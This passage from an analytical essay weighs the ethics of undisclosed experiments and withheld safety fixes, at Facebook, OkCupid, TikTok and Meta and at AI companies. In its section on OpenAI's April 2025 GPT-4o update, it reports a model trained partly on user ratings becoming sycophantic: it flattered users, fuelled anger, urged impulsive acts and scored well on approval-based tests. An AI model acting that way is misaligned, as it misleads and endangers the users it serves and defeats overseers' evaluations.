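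What users could reasonably expect depends partly on what they knew. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni initially defended Facebook by saying that most people surely realised that websites constantly manipulate their experience. A few days later, he admitted that he had been wrong and that a surprisingly large number of people had not known (Yarkoni, 2014, *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*). He still thought it counterproductive to attack one of the few companies that sometimes published its results. But his admission weakens the claim that users had accepted the practice, because people can't accept something they don't know about.

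Defenders who said that Facebook did this every day also risked justifying too much. A reply to Meyer in Slate (2015) welcomed regular experimentation but objected to each company being the "sole, unappealable, and unaccountable judge" of what is best for its users. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (2014) found the same division in the wider debate. Supporters weighed costs against benefits, whereas critics asked what entitled one side to experiment on the other. Better evidence that the harm was small would satisfy the supporters but do little to answer the critics' question.

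### danah boyd's objection to the debate

The technology researcher danah boyd thought both camps were arguing about the wrong thing. In the Social Media Collective's *What does the Facebook experiment teach us?* (2014), she argued that people were angry about the power that Facebook and other companies have over them through their data, and that the study gave them a concrete example of it.

Like Meyer, she starts from the fact that Facebook constantly manipulates feeds, but she draws a different conclusion. Suppose, she says, that Facebook used to show one negative post for every three positive ones and, because of the study, now shows one for every ten. Any harm from the study's single week would then seem small compared with the harm from all the negative posts Facebook had been showing every other week. But if people are happier because Facebook hides a friend's depressed posts, the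 friend loses support when he most needs it. Facebook makes choices like this daily without asking anyone, and outsiders don't know what it did with the study's results.

In boyd's view, review boards would not have solved this. She considers them an "abysmal mechanism" for ethics, built mainly to protect universities from liability, and thinks they have taught researchers to treat approval as the whole of ethics. Consent is limited too, because people often don't understand what they are agreeing to, and many accept Facebook's terms only because they feel they have no alternative. She proposed that companies set up ethics boards that include scholars and users and can examine every algorithm that affects people, whether or not the work is called research. She also wanted employees to have a way to report ethical concerns.

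For an AI company, this means that a board reviewing only the holdout would be focusing on the wrong decision. The company gives the March model to 99 million people without knowing how it will affect them over a year, and boyd would want somebody to examine that decision at least as closely as the decision to withhold the model from the other million.

Her account of the anger is an interpretation, drawn from conversations and public reactions. It gets some support from the commenters who were more upset that an algorithm chose which posts they saw than that Facebook had run an experiment. But even if she is right about what upset people, consent may still have mattered. People can be wronged by something that isn't the main cause of their anger, and a company can owe users an explanation of both its experiments and its ordinary algorithms.

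### OkCupid's false match scores

While the Facebook study was still being argued over, the dating site OkCupid disclosed a more blatant experiment. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), a post on the company's blog, described how OkCupid told pairs of users whom its formula rated a 30% match that they were a 90% match. The company wanted to know whether the formula worked or whether people got on simply because the site said they would. The false scores made people more likely to send a first message and to exchange four messages, which was OkCupid's measure of a real conversation. OkCupid then told some good matches that they were bad ones.

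Christian Rudder, a founder of OkCupid, defended the company's tests in a radio interview, *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014). He said that if OkCupid never checked its formula, it might be misleading all four million of its monthly visitors. Small groups of users therefore "bear a sort of cost" to keep the site good for everybody. He agreed that OkCupid had run the tests for its own purposes and not for the public good.

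Rudder was unusually frank in admitting that some users are made worse off for the benefit of others, which is also true of a holdout. His question was a good one too, because a company that compares only slightly different formulas will never discover that none of them works. But OkCupid gave users false information about the very thing they relied on it to tell them, whereas an ordinary holdout only leaves information out.

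Unlike Facebook, OkCupid debriefed people. Rudder said in the interview that it notified every user who had sent a message under a false score, but he didn't mention people who never wrote because they saw a falsely low score. Those people may have missed a good match. An AI company could make a similar mistake by debriefing only the people who were still using its assistant in July, since some of those the old model served worst would have left.

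### What carries over to holdouts

A holdout has one clear advantage over Facebook's experiment because it leaves people with a product they already had. Facebook removed posts from feeds that would otherwise have contained them. It was not considering the altered feeds for general release, whereas the model that holdout users keep was good enough for everyone in January.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because many people objected to the Facebook study even though it only left posts out of feeds and added nothing false. The advantage disappears for the April fix, because the old version is the dangerous one.

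Holdouts can last much longer than Facebook's experiment, which counts against them. The experiment involved 689,003 people for one week, or about 689,000 person-weeks. Withholding the April fix from a million people for thirteen weeks would amount to 13 million person-weeks, nearly twenty times as many. The defenders who thought consent could be waived based that view on the study adding little or no risk. They were considering one week of altered feeds, so a company can't apply their conclusion to a holdout of several months without showing that the risk is still small. A long holdout also gives the company time to look at early results and contact the people affected, which was hardly possible in a week.

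A company's experiment should be judged by what the company had reason to expect when it assigned people to groups, and by what it would have done if things had gone badly. It can't be justified afterwards by the effect turning out to be small. Facebook ran the study because it didn't know how large the effect would be, and Kramer and colleagues themselves argued that even a very small effect matters when it reaches so many people.

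Facebook might also have learned something about contagion without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which Kramer co-authored, found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and also of posts by their friends in other cities where it was dry. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015), Ferrara and Yang avoided manipulation, partly for ethical reasons, by observing what a random sample of Twitter users saw and wrote during one week. An AI company should look for such alternatives before it withholds an improvement from anyone, but it will find fewer of them, because nothing comparable to rain determines more or less by chance who uses an old model.

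The review history matters most when a company works with a university. Facebook relied on its terms of service, Cornell relied on Facebook having run the experiment, and the journal relied on what it took to be Cornell's approval. Each had a reason to leave the ethical review to someone else, so nobody asked whether the experiment was fair to the people in it. The same could easily happen if an AI company gave academics the results of a finished holdout, so someone outside the product team has to judge the holdout before the company assigns users to it. A review board might well have approved Facebook's study and waived consent, but it could have insisted on debriefing participants and excluding minors.

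Publication is the most awkward difference. People learned of Facebook's experiment more than two years after it happened, and only because the researchers chose to publish it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) states that the controversy would not have arisen if Facebook had manipulated emotions for purely internal purposes. The users' experience would have been the same. Fiske and Hauser, in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, describe experiments in commerce and on the internet as "ubiquitous and invisible", with no protection for participants beyond agreements they typically don't read.

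A company that runs a holdout without telling anyone therefore can't infer from a lack of complaints that users don't mind. It also has an incentive to stay quiet. Both boyd and the *Nature* signatories predicted that companies would respond to the outcry by hiding their research, and Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* says that this may have happened. The evidence is thin, because hidden research is hard to count. Meta still published its large experiments on suspected bots in 2025, and Facebook introduced an internal review process after the controversy.

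If a company has to ask for consent, review the experiment or explain it to participants only when it publishes, it can avoid these obligations by keeping the results private. Others then lose the knowledge that was supposed to justify the experiment. The obligations should depend on what the company does to the people in the holdout. Publishing is still worthwhile because it may mean other companies don't have to repeat the experiment, but the company should also tell participants, who could otherwise read about the study without knowing they were in it.

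## Safety measures withheld from users of TikTok and Facebook

TikTok allegedly did what the invented company does with its April fix. In early 2022, it withheld a protection against repetitive distressing videos from about 10% of its US users, an estimated 15 million people, according to a confidential company document and a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, Letitia James. One of these users was a 16-year-old boy from Long Island, who died by suicide 24 days after TikTok assigned him to the group. As of mid-November 2026, there was no reported ruling on whether these allegations are true.

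### The allegations and TikTok's reply

TikTok chooses videos for each user partly from what that user has watched, so someone who watches sad videos can end up with a feed full of them. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* describes a system TikTok developed in late 2021 to interrupt long runs of videos about depression, loneliness, self-harm or suicide. In December 2021, TikTok said publicly that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar content. In a letter to the company released by the U.S. Senate (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal complain that TikTok did not disclose its decision to withhold this system from a tenth of its US users.

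The main evidence is a 14-page document that TikTok wrote in March 2023, after *Bloomberg Businessweek* asked it about teen safety. TikTok handed the document over in litigation, a court sealed it, and *Businessweek* reported its contents in August 2026. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises that report. TikTok called the experiment a "backtest" and ran it for up to a year. In the document, TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos the boy saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. Some 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% did break them. TikTok wrote that its protection "did not take effect on this user by design".

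James amended her existing lawsuit on 31 August to include the holdout, and the amended complaint became public on 7 October. *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* (Carville and Mekelburg) reports that the complaint attributes its new claims about the holdout to the *Businessweek* story. Both accounts therefore rest on the same TikTok document, and the complaint does not independently confirm the story. The document is good evidence of what TikTok did, because the company wrote it about its own experiment and had no reason to invent something so damaging. But the public has seen only the parts that journalists and lawyers chose to quote.

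TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. In a court filing it confirmed that it runs tests in which some users keep "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. New York alleges that these users get an experience that is "less safe by design". Both statements could be true, because they use different baselines. A user without the protection may be as safe as she was the month before, but less safe than the 90% of users who have it. TikTok's reply is a version of the argument that held-out users lose nothing. If the protection worked, the reply fails for the same reason as that argument, because TikTok could have given the protection to everyone.

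### What the courts have decided

New York first sued in October 2024, and a judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *TikTok’s Motion to Dismiss Denied by NY State Court* (2025). Five judges voiced doubts about TikTok's arguments on appeal, Runyeon reported in April 2026 in *NY Panel Skeptical Of TikTok Bid To Ax AG's Addiction Suit*. Neither event helps to establish the allegations about the holdout, because both came before James made them and because judges at that stage ask only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim.

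Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content* reports a ruling on a different issue, in which the judge found that TikTok misled consumers about how it moderates content and how well its "restricted mode" works.

The allegations about the holdout may never reach a verdict. In September 2026 TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million to settle a similar lawsuit. Alabama will get $183.8 million of that only if enough other attorneys general also settle, according to Keller (2026) in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*. Alabama therefore gains financially if other states give up their chance of a trial. TikTok has also settled several cases brought by young users. Settling before trial helps companies keep internal documents out of public view, The Straits Times reports in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*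 (2026).

### What TikTok wanted to find out

TikTok could have had a respectable reason for a holdout in early 2022, because it may not have known whether its protection worked. A system that breaks up runs of sad videos might also keep a lonely teenager from seeing videos by people who describe how they recovered. If informed experts had disagreed about whether the protection would help, that equipoise could have justified a short experiment.

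The document, as quoted by Carville (2026) in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, gives a different reason, describing the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and "core metrics". Equipoise is uncertainty about what is better for users, so even real uncertainty about how a protection will affect a company's daily traffic does not qualify. If TikTok had learned that the protection reduced daily use by 1%, it still would not have known whether the protection had helped anyone.

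The "core metrics" in the quoted sentence might include some measure of safety, so the sentence doesn't establish that TikTok measured only its own interests. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked TikTok to list every metric it used. They accepted that testing whether a protection works is common practice, but objected to the apparent focus on engagement and to the inclusion of minors. They also asked whether TikTok had assessed the risk of withholding the protection before the test began, and what evidence it had at that time that repeated exposure to such videos could hurt people. The answers would help show whether the protection was an unproven improvement or a fix for an established serious harm. The senators had warned TikTok at an October 2021 hearing about "rabbit holes" of harmful videos, so the company at least knew of the concern.

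Even for measuring daily use, a 10% holdout was far larger than TikTok needed. Suppose half of its users open the app on a given day, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. By the formula for the size of a holdout, TikTok could detect a change of about 0.04 percentage points from a single day's data with a 10% holdout of 15 million people, and about 0.11 points with a 1% holdout of 1.5 million. TikTok would have withheld the protection from 13.5 million more people to detect changes smaller than about a tenth of a percentage point. According to Biometric Update, TikTok's own reviewers recommended that it exclude a much smaller share of users from the protection and keep accounts in such experiments for less time.

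### What one death can show

The internal review is direct evidence that TikTok put the boy's account in the holdout, that the protection was off, and that his feed was full of distressing videos. As Biometric Update points out, this does not by itself establish that TikTok caused his death. For that, it would also have to be true that the protection would have changed what he saw and that the change would have kept him alive.

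The fact that he was in the holdout proves little on its own. If one in ten US users was in it, about one in ten of the users who died by suicide that year would have been in it too, even if the protection had been useless. TikTok also reviewed his account because of what had happened to him. One person's history cannot show what that person would have seen in the other group.

TikTok was well placed to investigate the first link because it knew which videos each account received. It could have compared teenagers who had been watching videos similar to his before 25 January 2022, when it assigned him to the holdout, according to whether they then got the protection. If distressing videos made up 70% of the feeds in the holdout and 20% in the other group, the protection would very probably have changed his feed too. If the shares were 70% and 65%, it would probably have made little difference.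 (These percentages are invented.) The senators asked for the results of this comparison.

Almost 10% of the videos he saw, roughly 750, broke TikTok's rules and should not have been on the platform for anyone. The holdout doesn't explain why they were there, although the protection might have stopped some of them from reaching him.

The second link is much harder to investigate, even with 15 million people. At a suicide rate of one in 10,000 users per year, somewhat below the US rate, the holdout would have about 1,500 suicides in a year if the protection made no difference. Because this number varies by chance, withholding the protection would have to cause about 114 more deaths, an increase of nearly 8%, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It could easily miss an increase of 50 deaths. TikTok would also have to match accounts with death records, because its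 own logs don't record who has died.

Suppose it did so and found 1,614 deaths where it would have expected 1,500. That would be evidence that people had died because the protection was missing, but it wouldn't show which people. About 7% of the deaths would be extra, so there would be about a 7% chance that the protection would have saved someone picked at random from the 1,614. The chance would be higher for someone whose feed was full of suicide videos than for someone who watched cooking videos. The details of the boy's feed therefore matter, but the comparison is also needed to estimate how likely it is that the protection would have saved him.

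Whether TikTok wronged him does not depend on whether it caused his death. If TikTok had good reason to think the protection reduced a serious risk, it wronged everyone it exposed to that risk in order to measure traffic, including the great majority who were not harmed.

### A reset button that did nothing

In March 2023 TikTok introduced Algo Refresh, which lets users reset their recommendations, for instance when they keep getting videos they want to escape. New York's complaint also accuses TikTok of giving some of the people who tried to use it a version that looked normal but did nothing, which is worse than leaving a protection out. TikTok allegedly put more than 19,000 users in such a group before the launch, more than 28,000 in April and more than 16,000 in May. The total is over 63,000, but some people may have been counted more than once. The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok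 gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment* reports that these users allegedly included teenagers and children.

According to the complaint, TikTok called these "ghost" experiments and used them to compare time spent on the app and advertising revenue between people with the fake control and people with the real one. A product manager who worked on digital wellbeing objected in an internal chat that the feature was "about algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". Another employee replied that companies commonly test products this way, keeping the visible part of a feature and switching off its underlying function.

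TikTok has said publicly that it regularly tests new features to learn how they work in the real world, and that the lawsuit mischaracterises Algo Refresh. This doesn't directly address whether it gave people a button that did nothing. Unlike the evidence about the holdout, the evidence about Algo Refresh includes messages between employees, though the public has seen only the state's quotations from them.

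A fake reset button does have a scientific purpose, which is to separate the effect of new recommendations from the effect of pressing the button. People who press a reset button are already unhappy with their feeds, so a company can't learn much by comparing them with people who never press it. Pressing the button may also make someone feel better about her feed before any videos change. Drug trials use placebos for the same reason, but with the patients' agreement, whereas TikTok's users allegedly thought they had reset their feeds.

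That false belief can harm users. A girl who presses a button and believes it has reset her feed has less reason to close the app, block accounts or ask her mother for help than if she knew she had no way to reset it. When the same videos keep coming, she may conclude that nothing will stop them.

The fake control also overrides users' choices. A company running an ordinary holdout can say it doesn't know which version each user would prefer, but everyone in the placebo groups had just told TikTok they wanted different recommendations. They were probably also at higher risk than average, because some people press such a button to get away from videos that upset them. The original app had no such button and gave no false assurance, so TikTok can't defend the fake one by saying it merely left people with the original experience.

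The employee's defence that such tests are common is somewhat persuasive for trivial features. Few people would mind if a button for changing an icon's colour failed for a random group. The product manager's objection was specific to this feature, which was meant to give people control. An AI company would be doing the same thing if it offered users a switch to stop its assistant from raising painful subjects they had mentioned, and the switch did nothing for one user in a hundred.

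TikTok could have learned most of what it wanted without the pretence by telling a random half of the people who pressed the button that their feeds would reset in a week. Knowing about the delay might have changed how they used the app and made the comparison less clean, but they could have decided what to do while they waited.

It is unclear how much people lost by getting the fake button. New York alleges that even the real one reset recommendations for only 200 videos, after which TikTok began using the person's earlier history again. At the boy's rate of 540 videos a day, the reset would last less than half a day. If the allegation is true, people with the fake button missed a brief change, and people with the real one may also have believed they had more control than they did.

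### What Facebook did before 2021

Facebook withheld protections from random groups of users before TikTok's holdout. This became known in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, shared more than 1,300 internal documents that journalists called the Facebook Papers. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists the documents that Gizmodo later published, including "Deep Dive On Minimal Integrity Holdout" and "Maximum Integrity Holdout". "Integrity" was Facebook's word for its work against harmful and low-quality content.

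The first title refers to the experiment whose effect on use had reversed after two years. Its users went without protections against clickbait and other poor material for at least those two years, twice the maximum length of TikTok's backtest. But going without a protection against suicide videos for a month is more serious. The second title suggests an experiment that gave some users stronger protections than everyone else. If so, Facebook could have studied the value of protecting people without taking away protections they already had.

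Social Media Today's *So what have we learned from the latest disclosure* quotes an account of another experiment, on ranking in general, in which a Facebook researcher nearly turned off the News Feed's ranking algorithm for 0.05% of users in February 2018. That was around a million of the about two billion people on Facebook at the time. These users used Facebook much less and hid 50% more posts. The researcher found these large effects with a share of users 200 times smaller than TikTok's.

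### Meta's seven-day rule

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now publishes a rule for one kind of integrity holdout. Under this rule, Meta delays acting on a small subset of the content that breaks its rules, so that it can compare what happens with and without enforcement. The delay lasts at most seven days. Meta never delays action on severe violations, such as images of child sexual exploitation.

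This policy addresses two of the worst features of TikTok's alleged holdout. Each delay ends automatically after a week, so a short experiment can't turn into a year-long one. The company has also decided in advance not to withhold protection against some harms, whatever it might learn by doing so. In the earlier invented example of a fix that prevents 30 serious harms a month among a million users, a seven-day limit on withholding the fix would reduce the extra cases from 180 to about seven. The exemption for severe harms should reduce them to zero.

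Meta also runs holdouts on posts instead of people, delaying the removal of some posts that break its rules. No user spends months in a group without protection, and the burden is spread across everyone who sees a delayed post. But Meta can always choose new posts, so at any moment it may be knowingly leaving up some that break its rules. Limiting how long each post stays up also does little to reduce the harm from posts that spread fast. If a post gets most of its views in the first two days, most of the harm is done before Meta removes it on the seventh.

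Some of that harm falls on people who aren't part of the comparison. Suppose a boy's classmates post a humiliating picture of him and he reports it. If Meta decides that the picture breaks its rules but puts it in a holdout, the delay harms him, although the experiment may only record how other people react to the picture. It therefore matters to him whether bullying counts as severe, but in its published rule Meta gives only one example, child exploitation. Meta also doesn't say there how small the "small subset" is or whether the limits are stricter when children are involved.

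The rule covers only content that breaks Meta's standards. A company could follow it and still run TikTok's alleged holdout, which withheld a change in how TikTok recommended videos, because most of the videos the boy saw broke no rule. An AI company would face the same problem, since its assistant can encourage a user's despair over many conversations without any single reply breaking a content rule. The company would have to apply its time limit to protections as well as to individual replies.

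A seven-day limit also restricts what Meta can learn. Meta can repeat these holdouts for years to measure how a week's delay affects the spread of harmful posts, but it can't use them to learn what happens to people who go without a protection for a year. When the harms are severe, a company should forgo that knowledge. A longer holdout might be acceptable for milder harms, such as clickbait, but Meta's rule doesn't specify when.

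Meta also doesn't promise to tell the people affected. It published the rule, so anyone who finds the page has a general warning that such holdouts exist, which is more than TikTok's users had. But someone who saw a post whose removal was delayed won't learn from the page that Meta had already judged it harmful, and the boy who reported the picture won't learn why it stayed up. Meta could tell both of them after the week ended without affecting the results, because it would have finished collecting the data.

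## Undisclosed tests and model changes in AI assistants

OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT's model on small groups of users, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has confirmed a test on some of its new customers. Neither company mentions a long-term holdout from a model or a safety fix in its accounts of the publicly known tests and failed updates, and the journalists who covered them haven't reported one. This is only weak evidence that AI companies don't run such holdouts, because a company could run one without disclosing it and its users would struggle to notice. Tribbia's remark that many companies won't put up with the trouble of keeping people on an old language model is stronger evidence that holdouts are uncommon.

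The public cases instead involve shorter tests and changes that companies made for all users. They are still useful for judging holdouts because they show how an update can go wrong and how people react when a company changes their assistant without telling them.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

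Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed their suspicion. The company released the update because users had responded well.

The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault, because a model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the test by the same kind of rating, along with people's preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT.

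OpenAI's two explanations lead to different conclusions about whether a long holdout would have done better. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A long holdout is meant to address that problem. Three days later, OpenAI put more weight on what its tests had failed to measure.

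The timing supports the later explanation. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday early use and user feedback had shown it that something was wrong, so it had needed better measures more than extra months of testing. A milder version of the fault might have pleased people for much longer without drawing complaints. In that case, only a long comparison would have shown whether the flattery was harming them.

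The release took about a day, so the last users to get the update avoided it for a day at most. If OpenAI had kept a random 1% of its weekly users on the earlier version, about 5 million people would have avoided the update altogether and kept the better model, but the company doesn't report doing this. OpenAI could not have claimed credit for protecting them, because it expected the update to help. Still, the episode confirms that a model can pass its maker's tests without being a proven improvement when it is released.

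Once OpenAI recognised the fault, the safety fix was to return to the earlier version. If it had left 1% of its users, or 5 million people, on the sycophantic version until October, it could have learned a great deal about how months of flattery affect people. But those users would have been left with a model that OpenAI had just publicly linked to mental health risks. They would have had the newer model and been deprived of the safety fix.

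### Tests on Claude Code users

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a plan mode in which it outlines its approach to a task before writing any code. In March 2026, a developer building a tool to display these plans found signs of an A/B test in Claude Code's binary, the compiled file that runs on a user's computer. *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* reports that Anthropic ran the test with GrowthBook software under the name "tengu_pewter_ledger". Its four variants, named null, trim, cut and cap, gave users progressively less of the plan. Anthropic had not told users they were in the test, and some of them were paying $200 a month.

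A shorter plan isn't necessarily worse. A programmer may read a ten-line plan carefully but skip one that runs to a hundred lines, so Anthropic could have been unsure which length was best. But the plan is also the user's chance to spot a mistake before the assistant acts on it. Someone who gets a stripped-down plan has less to check and doesn't know that other customers see more. Anthropic could have announced that it was varying plan length without saying who had which version, and would probably have lost little. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's April account of faults in the product, doesn't mention the test.

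The developer could find this test because part of Claude Code runs on users' machines. When a company compares two models on its servers, users have no file to inspect. The tests that have become public are therefore probably a small and unrepresentative share of those AI companies run.

Another test became public by mistake in April 2026. Anthropic's pricing page briefly listed Claude Code only under the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, and no longer under the $20 Pro plan. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, found no announcement of the change. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, then wrote on Twitter that the company was "running a small test on ~2% of new prosumer signups" and that existing subscribers were unaffected.

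Willison, a programmer who teaches people to use Claude Code, doubted the figure because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new page. Avasare later said that Anthropic had changed the public page and the documentation by mistake, and the company reversed both changes. The mistake would explain why so many people outside the test saw the new terms. Afterward, Willison wondered whether the test was still running out of public view.

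The new customers in this test were better off than held-out users in one respect, because they could see the terms before paying and could go to a competitor. But if they saw only the new terms, they had no reason to know that most other new customers could get Claude Code for a fifth of the price. The test also seems to have had a mainly commercial purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes Avasare's explanation that usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since Anthropic designed its plans. Meyer's defence of low-risk experiments doesn't obviously cover this test, since she accepted that her argument left out experiments meant to get more money out of customers.

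The test also caused problems for people who weren't in it. Willison spent an hour trying to find out what had happened, and began to think a competitor's tool would be safer to teach.

### Faults that were not experiments

Around the same time, many Claude Code users were complaining that the tool had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which it describes as a randomised test.

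| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, but users found the tool less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

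Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is consistent with what happened, because all three changes were to the software around the models and did not affect developers who used the models directly. But the distinction made no practical difference to people using Claude Code. The first change also deliberately traded a little intelligence for speed, although Anthropic explained it in a message inside the product.

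Users could not easily tell a fault from an experiment, or either from their own mistakes. Nolan quotes Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai as saying that the decline made people question the quality of their own work. Others felt that Anthropic had "gaslit" them, because it had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Even after the company explained the faults, many suspected that it had been rationing computing power. Unannounced tests make such suspicions more reasonable, because customers know that the company sometimes changes the product without telling them.

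Nobody could say with confidence how much worse the tool had become. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation when it examined the instruction to write less. Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things and Kennedy's may reflect all three changes. Anthropic would have had a much clearer comparison if it had withheld each change from a small random group of users.

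Such a group might also have helped Anthropic find the causes sooner. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug in the second change hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that any change that could make the tool less intelligent will roll out gradually, with "soak periods" that give faults time to appear before the change spreads further. As with any staged rollout, this wait is much easier to justify than a six-month holdout.

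### When people want the old model back

Some users object to being moved to a new model, the opposite of a held-out user's complaint. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most people's access to the older model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes protests by thousands of users under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option and later scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

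Some users complained for reasons other than attachment to GPT-4o's personality. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some had lost a way of working that depended on a particular model. Others suspected that ChatGPT's new, hidden model picker was sending their questions to cheaper, less capable models.

In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues studied the change to GPT-5 and an earlier change to Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The researchers collected 54,861 posts made on Reddit forums about the two products in the 30 days before and after each update. They used a language model to classify the posts by sentiment and emotion, and two of the researchers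 checked 350 by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026).

Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Replika's figure stayed high on 29 of the 30 days after the update. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT posts, also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

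El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* gives effect sizes for sadness of 2.67 standard deviations at Replika and 1.41 at ChatGPT. The Replika figure is too large to describe individual posts. Even if no posts had been sad before the update and all the negative ones were sad afterwards, the rise from 0% to 38% would be only about 1.1 standard deviations. The researchers probably compared daily averages, which vary far less than single posts. These numbers therefore can't be compared with the effects of 0.02 or 0.05 standard deviations that platforms have found among individual users.

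The study also included seven surveys with 1,452 people in total. Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing a favourite app, brand or car, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. De Freitas (2026) adds in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that they were imagining grief and not just annoyance with a product. Replika users also felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Makers of companion apps therefore have more reason than makers of general assistants to worry about how an abrupt change will affect users.

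This evidence doesn't show how many users suffer when a company updates a model. De Freitas points out that people who post on Reddit are not typical users and that the study measured language, not clinical symptoms. The researchers counted posts, and angry users may be more likely to post after an update than contented ones. The two updates were unusually drastic, so they are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Without a randomised comparison, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of losing the old model from those of the publicity and protest that followed.

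A well-meant change can cause this kind of distress too. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) count safety interventions among the events that end people's relationships with AI companions. They expect such endings to become more common as regulators demand protection for vulnerable users. They also found that no platform had deliberately designed a way to end these relationships.

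Held-out users lose the model they are used to when the holdout ends. The hypothetical company's million held-out users get three updates' worth of changes on one day in July. Those who like the January model have also had four more months than other users to grow attached to it. The company should warn held-out users before switching them to the newer model, even if it has kept the holdout secret until then.

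### Moving users to a safer model

In September 2025, ChatGPT users objected that OpenAI was switching them, without clear notice, to a model meant to be safer. They had a stronger case against the lack of notice than against the switch. If a company has good evidence that one model is more likely to harm people in distress, it may reasonably refuse to provide that model, even to someone who prefers it. But it can tell users that it has switched models, and they need to know this to judge the answers they get.

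A held-out user may have the same complaint, because she too may be using a different model from the one she thinks she has. But a user whom OpenAI switches to another model without notice may at least be safer for it, whereas a user who doesn't get the April fix faces a danger she might have avoided if she had known.

### Which fixes can reach held-out users

A company can often switch off one feature of a website without changing the rest, but this is much harder with a language model. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single new version. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so someone in a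 six-month holdout would have missed two or three of them.

A new model can be better in some ways and worse in others. When Anthropic tested models on the faulty code that had made Claude Code forgetful, Opus 4.7 found the bug and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. Opus 4.7 is also wordier. Nolan reports that in tests by the security company Veracode, it introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A programmer kept on an older model might therefore miss an improvement in finding bugs but be no worse off on security.

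A safety fix can be part of such a bundle. If the hypothetical company trained its April fix into a new model, it can't copy just the fix into the January model. It would have to either retrain the January model, which might change it in other ways, or end the holdout.

Many fixes, however, don't require changing the model. On the Sunday night before it withdrew the sycophantic update, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. The full return to the earlier version began on Monday and took about 24 hours. A company can also change the system prompt for an old model, or add a filter that blocks dangerous answers before users see them.

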